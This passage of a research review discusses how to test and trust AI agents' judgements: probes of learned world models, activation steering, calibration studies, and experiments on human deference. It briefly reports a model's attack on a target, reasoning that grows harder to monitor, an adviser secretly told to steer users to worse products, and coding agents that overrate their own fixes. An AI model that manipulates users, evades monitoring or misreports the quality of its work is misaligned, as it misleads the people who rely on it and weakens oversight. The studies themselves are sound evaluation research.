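The researchers then asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, recorded as lists of positions. The model predicted the next positions almost perfectly. When they tested it with a version of the inductive bias probe, it made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

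For a more direct check, they trained the model further to state the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, that force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers supplied the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers.

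The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. The formulas may not describe anything the model computes, because such a program returns the best formula it can find even for a set of errors. But they show that the model's answers followed no single simple law. The same search recovered Newton's law when the researchers gave a comparison method the true masses and positions.

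A light planet follows almost the same path round a heavy sun whatever its mass, so the model may have had no way to learn that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their search for formulas by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training examples, which left the changing distance as the main thing to work out.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own vector, which started out random. The model therefore had to learn which intervals were close together, and it did so only partly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained vectors, they could explain about 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as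 four blurred clouds. A model can hardly work out how force depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

They gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the models predicted from their own predictions, and in the predicted orbits planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the models to correct such errors, and they then beat the models that used intervals.

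Even then, the models did not learn Newton's physics until the researchers restricted how much of the orbit they could use. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, the last bends it towards the sun, and the formula uses nothing from earlier in the orbit.

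When a model could use only two past positions, a linear probe explained 99.9% of the variation in the force. When it could use 100, the probe explained only about 90%, but could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model using 100 positions fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. This model also made more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

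This reply shows that the failure could have been avoided, but the evidence for the repair is weaker than the evidence for the failure. Liu and colleagues identified both models with linear probes, which show that the forces can be read from the network's activations but not that its predictions depend on them. The sun's mass never changed in their simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which was part of the input. They also relied on prior knowledge of Newton's laws when they chose to use two positions. Running Vafa and colleagues' force test on the repaired model would be a stronger check.

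The ellipses also show that a model can fail a test for one world model and still have another. If a model fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions, its forecast would change if those positions were different, so the forecast is a grounded judgement by the definition used for pumps. The ellipse is inadequate when someone needs something it doesn't supply, such as the force on the planet.

All these models were small and learned from a single kind of sequence. Language models learn from text that states Newton's law explicitly, so they may fail in different ways.

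### Better actions that agents don't take

Luo and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20b acting as agents. All three are small language models, well behind today's leading ones. In a maze on a five-by-five grid, the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and has 24 moves to reach a goal. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it searches for a product that matches an instruction and receives a reward from 0 to 1 based on the match.

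The agents often got stuck repeating moves. Qwen2.5-7B repeated a pair of moves, such as left, right, left, right, in 81% of its mazes and reached the goal in only 13%. It was still keeping track of the maze, since a probe could read from the model which of the 25 cells were free, blocked or still unknown, and got the whole map right about 80% of the time. But the prompt listed every cell the agent had discovered, which makes this accuracy less impressive.

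The more interesting probe read the value of each possible action, meaning how good its consequences were likely to be. In the maze, this was

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where d is the length of the shortest known route from the cell sₐ, which the agent reaches by taking action a, to the goal g. Unknown cells counted as free. In the shop, the researchers estimated a product's value by letting the agent continue 40 times after clicking on it and averaging the rewards. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions from the model's activations, recorded before it began its answer.

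The table gives the results as shares of all the states tested.

| Task and model | Agent chose a worse action | Agent chose a worse action and the probe ranked the better one higher | Agent was right and the probe was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Maze, gpt-oss-20b | 37.7% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Maze, Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
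| Shop, gpt-oss-20b | 44.8% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 50.1% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The probe found the better action in at least 95% of the maze states where the agent went wrong, and in 79–89% of such states in the shop. The maze probe also worked where the agent had to make a detour, so it wasn't just picking the move that pointed towards the goal.

The results show that the agents' activations contained, in a simple form, the information needed to identify the better action. They do not establish that the agents knew which action was better, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples which activation patterns go with good moves, and the agents never received those labels. The error rates for the shop may be unusually high, because Luo and colleagues kept only pages on which the agent chose different products when they sampled its decision repeatedly.

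### Steering the agent towards the better action

If the agent used the value that the probe reads, pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change its choice. Luo and colleagues found that this had little effect when they set the size of the push by the probe's readings. Larger pushes changed the agent's choice at some layers, but not consistently.

They had more success with a direction learned from the model's own responses to changes. For the maze, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was blocked in one and free in the other. They recorded how the activations differed, Δh, and how the values in the probe's reading differed, Δv. They then found the matrix B that best predicts one from the other, by minimising

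Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The first term measures prediction error, and the second keeps the numbers in B small. To change the value by δv, the push to apply is Bδv. The researchers call this *Natural Value Transport*. In the shop, they compared pairs of products on the same page instead of altering the prompt.

The method shifted the agents' preferences most consistently in the later layers. Pushes of the same size in random directions and pushes from a scrambled version of the method did not have the same effect, so the shift depended on the direction of the push, not just on disturbing the model.

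In a final experiment, the probe chose an action at each step and the push moved the agent towards it. In the shop, Qwen2.5-32B's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The other two models gained about 0.03 and 0.04. In the maze, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, gpt-oss-20b's from 58% to 64% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. The success rates come from only 100 test mazes, so the smaller gains may be partly luck.

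These gains show that the agents could act better without further training, but not how much of the improvement came from the agents' own evaluations, since the steering also used what the probe had learned from shortest routes and trial purchases. Even with steering, the Qwen2.5-7B agent failed in 70 of 100 mazes, although the probe ranked the best move first in about 98% of the maze states tested.

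The models were also tested with little reasoning, since the two Qwen models have no special reasoning mode and the researchers set gpt-oss-20b to low effort. A model that reasons at length might write down the relevant facts and then act on them. Tang and colleagues' robot controller did much worse when it reasoned less, which suggests that the amount of reasoning can matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues' finding therefore needs to be tested again on current reasoning agents.

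For these small models, at least, poor decisions did not always come from missing information. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's account, in which other mechanisms can override a useful one. It may also explain why some agents print a solution on the screen and then carry on without using it.

### Detecting an ignored image

An internal test would be especially useful when an agent has the evidence and answers correctly. *Mirage Probes* looks in a model's activations for a sign that its answer about an image isn't based on the image. It reports results for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

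To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of answers that did and didn't rest on the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model instead expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

Differences in topic could have revealed the labels, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword every question four times. They then looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. The two versions in each pair have the same image and almost the same question.

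On the pairs, linear probes on the activations at the end of each layer were 65–75% accurate for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier given only the words of the answers scored 58–67% for Ovis and 45–59% for Qwen. The probes therefore used information beyond wording, although on one set of medical questions the Ovis probes beat the classifier by about one point.

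A probe that compared the model's activations with and without the image did much better, at 71–97%. But the label depends on what the model did without the image, so the probe may be detecting that the model is about to decline in that condition. That would be little evidence of how the model used the image when it had one.

More seriously, *Mirage Probes* would label an answer mirage-like if the model could have reported a fracture from the doctor's note alone, even if it had also examined the X-ray. The probes therefore detect whether the model would have answered without the image, rather than whether it ignored the image. An alteration test would give better labels. Researchers could replace the X-ray with one of an unbroken wrist and see whether the model changes its answer.

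*Mirage Probes* also proposes that mirages have two causes. A model may guess from the text, or it may build up a false image internally and answer from that. To measure how much the text helps, the researchers define the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

This measure compares the probability the model gives to the correct answer a* after reading the question Q with the probability it gives after the bare prompt "What is the answer?", written Q∅. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the questions typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, which asks about medical scans, the average was −0.41, so the questions typically made the correct answer less probable. Mirages were still common on VQA-RAD, and the probes worked best there.

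The researchers hypothesize that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from false internal images. If so, removing leaky questions from benchmarks would not eliminate the mirages. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has found such an image or changed one to see whether the answer changes too.

### What internal evidence can settle

Internal evidence is most useful when combined with an alteration test. Suppose an agent judges pump 37 sound both before and after someone damages a bearing. If good probes find no sign of the damage at any layer, the agent probably never registered it, and a clearer report or a better sensor might help. If a probe does detect the damage, researchers can copy the activations from the damaged case into a run on the sound pump. If they copy the right activations and the verdict still doesn't change, the later layers are not using that information, and a better sensor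 would not help.

Similar questions arise when a model misbehaves. The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack did not show whether the model believed its target was a real person and carried on anyway, or did not believe it. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and warns that written reasoning is becoming a less adequate guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

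Interpretability tools are not yet dependable enough to replace other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Methods that translate activations into text have improved, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but Anthropic's team does not consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

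Results can depend heavily on the details of a method. Anthropic's "J-lens" reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging measurements from many positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions can corrupt this average. Their new version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readings, and it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary.

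Probes and interventions also require access to the model's activations, which a hospital or factory doesn't have if it uses a closed model through the developer's interface. It can only change the X-ray or the bearing and see whether the verdict changes.

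## How far to trust an agent's judgement

A hospital using a closed model can't inspect the model's activations, but it still has to decide which of the agent's diagnoses to act on. Its trust is appropriate if it relies more on a diagnosis when that diagnosis is more likely to be right for the particular patient. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) describes the two errors that researchers usually study. People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong recommendation, and under-rely on it when they override a right one.

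How far to trust an agent can depend on which verdict it gives. Agent B, which reads the sensors, is right about 97% of the pumps it passes but only 78% of those it flags. An owner who knows only that agent B is right 95% of the time will trust it too much when it flags a pump.

### A good record or a sound process

Some philosophers think a good track record is enough reason to trust a judgement. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, takes a similar view of AI, saying that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. Doctors often rely on track records too. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before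 anyone knew how it relieved pain.

Marchal and colleagues nonetheless ask for more than a track record. They want an agent to supply an audit trail showing its evidence, the tools it used and how it weighed conflicting sources. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that other people can try to prove it wrong. One of their reasons is that if agents produce new knowledge, or come to know more than people in some field, nobody will be able to check their answers, and evaluators will have to examine the reasoning instead.

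An agent's record also describes only the cases it came from. Agent A passes every pump without reading its data, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 70% at a site where 30% of pumps are failing. That drop is predictable from how agent A reaches its verdicts, but not from the 90% alone.

It is hard to find out how an agent reached a judgement, because its written reasoning can be a poor guide to the process. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation gave people misplaced confidence in a system. Readers who treat an audit trail as proof may therefore trust an agent more than they should.

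Removal and alteration tests give evidence about how an agent reaches its verdicts without relying on the agent's own account. Their results are still a track record, but on cases that researchers chose so that habit alone would fail. An ordinary track record is enough to justify trusting the agent if the new cases resemble the old ones and someone keeps checking the outcomes. The more a new setting differs from the old one, the more the deployer needs to know about what the agent's verdicts depend on.

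### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Most users have neither a record nor test results, so they go by how an answer reads. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied what happens when the answer is wrong. Two of the three also helped to write the theory of epistemia. The five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also see advice from a model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that would mislead the model, so its advice was almost always wrong.

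The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not tested |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not tested |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 7% |

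In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, with much the same effect. Across the experiments, participants without money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers where participants had none. The second experiment also measured confidence, which rose on average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

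Financial incentives helped a little. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. This was still well below the 33% that people with the same incentive got right without the AI.

AI models answer most everyday questions correctly, so people who have found them reliable have a reason to defer to them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was so bad, but the participants didn't know it was bad. The experiments do show that participants could seldom tell whether an answer was right by reading it, and that receiving an answer made them much more confident. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments with mostly correct advice, in which case it would do less harm if participants stopped answering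 "I don't know".

User satisfaction is no better a guide. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some consulted an adviser secretly instructed to promote a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. The two versions of this adviser multiplied the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one version helpful and 79% the other.

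### Fifty analysts and a coin

Experts might resist, because they can judge an argument on its merits. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

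The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives examples, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was told to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

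This is in effect an alteration test on people. The researchers changed the agent's preference, which had no bearing on which option was better, and checked whether the analysts' choices changed too. On the four analytical choices, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way and matched the agent half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

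*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Neither experience nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. But most of the influence came before analysts had taken a side. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

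The analysts left most of this out of their accounts. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager reading such a report can't tell whether the expert who signed it reached the same conclusion independently.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and they registered their main plan only after 17 participants had started.

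Both options were defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake, and these results don't show that the analysts trusted it too much. The agent had also been told to take a side, and the analysts were new to farming. In a separate check without that instruction, the agent still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If several teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, their agreement may reflect the agent's default choices rather than the data.

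### When relying on the agent pays

Refusing an agent's help can be a bigger mistake than accepting it. In the same trial, IT之家 reports, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. The group without the agent was small, but the gap is large. The agent prevented many outright errors, though it also decided questions that had no clear answer.

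*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found a similar benefit in security work. In Microsoft's trial of its own agent, analysts who used it to sort reports of suspicious emails were 77% more accurate in their verdicts than a control group. By contrast, The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an older study in which radiologists did not benefit on average from a tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the tool's confident predictions with their own.

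The expertise to evaluate the work seems to matter more than a general attitude to AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science assessment that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less. Their approach suits an assessment in which a wrong answer is worse than a blank, but it would be wasteful where the agent is nearly always right.

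### Whether agents know when they are wrong

An agent could help by reporting how confident it is. Its reports are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish this from discrimination, which is whether the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score measures both at once:

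Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of verdicts, cᵢ is the stated confidence in verdict i, and yᵢ is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three agents each give 20 verdicts and get 14 right:

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) / 20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 20 | 0.21 |
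| 90% on ten verdicts (9 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) / 20 | 0.17 |

The agent that always states 90% scores no better than one that always states 50%, which gets 0.25 however often it is right. The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but only the last agent's reports help anyone choose which verdicts to check. The score also rewards honesty. If an agent states confidence c and its real chance of being right is p, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when c = p.

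*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents could judge finished work. It used three models, all of which now have successors. Agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished repair and estimated the chance that it worked. The last column shows the score each reviewer would have got if it had always given the model's actual success rate as its estimate.

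| Model | Average estimate | Real success rate | Brier score | Score for always stating the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three reviewers did worse than they would have by answering 50% for every repair. They could read the code but couldn't run the tests, which would have been the most informative check. Agents that can run tests may therefore judge their work better.

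Seeing the repair may even have made the estimates less useful. For each model, estimates made before the work separated later successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences could be due to chance. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a browser setting without outside documentation. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a plausible repair, which turned out to fail.

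Asking the reviewer to look for bugs produced better estimates. One repair added a field to the list of data that a program fetched. The ordinary reviewer gave the repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly found that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave the repair a 25% chance. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the reviewer became less confident but no better at telling them apart. With Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by 16 points for failed repairs and 8 for successful ones. This change is more useful because it helps separate the two, although with so few tasks it could be luck. A deployer can correct general overconfidence by comparing past estimates with results, but that correction won't help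 distinguish good repairs from bad ones.

Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task, and rewarded it for accurate estimates, as measured by the Brier score. In a simulated household, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not get worse at the tasks. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.

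For an inspection agent, this would be the difference between knowing that a type of pump is hard to judge and knowing that a particular inspection went wrong. An agent can learn from general experience which types are hard to judge, and this is useful for deciding which pumps a person should check. To know that a particular inspection went wrong, the agent has to notice something about that inspection.

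### Six verdicts in a row

An agent that is right 90% of the time sounds dependable until a job needs several right verdicts. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets six in a row right is

0.9⁶ = 0.53

The same figure applies to an agent that must complete six steps without a mistake, or judge one case correctly six times in a row. For repeated judgements of one case, the figure depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose two agents each judge 100 pumps six times. Agent C has a 90% chance of judging each pump correctly on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Agent D always judges the same 90 pumps correctly and the other 10 wrongly. Both are 90% accurate, but agent C will be right all six times on about 53 pumps, and agent D on 90.

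Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, agent C scores 0.64 and agent D scores 1.

Agent D is more consistent than agent C, but its errors are harder to find. When agent C makes a mistake, another run will probably contradict it, and the majority verdict of five runs would be right 99% of the time. When agent D makes a mistake, all five runs give the same wrong answer. A deployer can therefore use consistency to judge whether repeated runs will expose errors, but an agent with a perfect consistency score may still make them.

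Real agents make some errors that vary between runs and some that recur. Nesta, a British charity that works on innovation, had an agent redo an analysis its own staff had completed. The agent's choice of model changed the main result by up to 100% between runs, which anyone comparing the runs would notice. But the staff had found that the data violated core assumptions of the method, and the agent missed this in every run. Errors on Kim and colleagues' medical questions also tended to recur from run to run.

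In another of Nesta's tests, the agent fitted one kind of statistical model whenever it worked in the programming language R and reported a different kind of result in Python. Nesta attributes the difference to the most popular software in each language. Since the research question was the same, the agent was following the conventions of its tools rather than choosing what suited the question.

Agents' reliability has improved less than their ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that accuracy rose, but consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. They treat safety as a separate requirement and leave harm out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

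### When a check is worth its cost

The chance of an error has to be weighed against what the error would cost. If p is the chance that a verdict is wrong, L the loss if nobody catches the error, and C the cost of a check that would catch it, then checking is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose an engineer charges 100 to inspect a pump, and an agent causes a loss of 2,000 if it passes a failing pump as sound. Inspecting a pump is worth the fee if the chance that the agent has wrongly passed it is above 100/2,000, or 5%.

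| Agent and site | "Sound" verdicts that are wrong | Expected loss per verdict | Worth a check at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10% of pumps failing | 10% | 200 | Yes |
| B, 10% of pumps failing | 3 of 91, or 3.3% | 66 | No |
| A, 30% of pumps failing | 30% | 600 | Yes |
| B, 30% of pumps failing | about 12% | about 232 | Yes |

The last row assumes that agent B is as good at reading sensors as before. It still catches 70% of failing pumps, so it misses 9 of the 30. It still passes 88 of every 90 sound pumps, or about 68 of the 70. This means 9 of its roughly 77 "sound" verdicts are wrong. It misses more failing pumps only because it sees more of them. Its "sound" verdicts need checking once the share of failing pumps reaches just under 15%.

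Alarms require a separate calculation. Agent B is wrong about 2 of the 9 pumps it reports as faulty, so checking an alarm is worth the cost if a needless repair would cost more than 450.

Owners should be cautious about a figure like 3 in 91. With so few errors, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, which includes rates above the 5% threshold. An owner could keep checking agent B's verdicts until the results give enough confidence that the rate is below 5%.

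A useful confidence report would make checking cheaper by showing which verdicts to check. Suppose agent B marks 20 of its 91 "sound" verdicts as doubtful, and 2 of the 3 missed failures are among them. The error rate is 10% in that group, which is high enough to justify checking, and 1.4% among the other 71, which is not. Checking only the doubtful 20 would cost 2,000, and the one failure still missed would cost another 2,000, for a total of 4,000. Checking none would cost 6,000 in missed failures, and checking all 91 would cost 9,100.

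The rule also assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only a fraction q of them, checking pays when q × p × L > C. An engineer who dismantles the pump will catch nearly everything, but a reviewer who reads the agent's report and tends to agree with it might catch 40%. Then checking even agent A's verdicts at the first site wouldn't be worth the fee, since 0.4 × 0.1 × 2,000 is only 80. The verdicts would be as risky as before, so the owner would need a better check. The trial with the 50 analysts suggests that reviewers who work alongside an agent from the start may catch few of its errors of judgement.

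### An order of work for deployers

An organisation should decide what results it needs before it sees any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the test runs begin. It also keeps the measures separate, because a combined score would let a good result on one hide a bad result on another. After that, the work can go in this order:

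1. Run removal and alteration tests on the organisation's own cases, with more repeats where results vary or mistakes are expensive. An agent that fails here may still be useful for routine cases, but its verdicts deserve no more trust than the usual answer for cases of that kind.

2. Audit a sample of traces, including some that ended in the right verdict. Look for ignored evidence, unresolved contradictions and claims that the agent never checked. This step supplements the tests but can't replace them.

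3. Measure calibration on local cases whose outcomes are known. Past projects are a convenient source, as in Nesta's test, if the agent can't find the old answers. Work out the error rate separately for each kind of verdict, and see whether stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If it doesn't, ignore it when deciding what to check.

4. Set checks by the stakes, using those error rates and the cost of each kind of mistake. Slip some known errors in among the verdicts to find out how many the reviewers catch. KIberblick suggests that people note their own view before they consult the agent and ask it for the best case against its recommendation. Where the rule says that checking doesn't pay, go on checking a small random sample anyway. Otherwise the owner of the pumps would learn that more of them were failing only when they broke down.

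5. Repeat the tests when the model or the setting changes. A new model may be more accurate overall and still ignore evidence that the old one used, much as GPT-5.2 answered questions about deleted charts more often than GPT-5.1. New instructions, tools or sensors can also change what a verdict depends on. If only the mix of cases has changed, the owner can start by recalculating the error rates, as in the move from 10% to 30% of pumps failing, and then check a fresh sample to see whether the agent still catches 70% of the failures.
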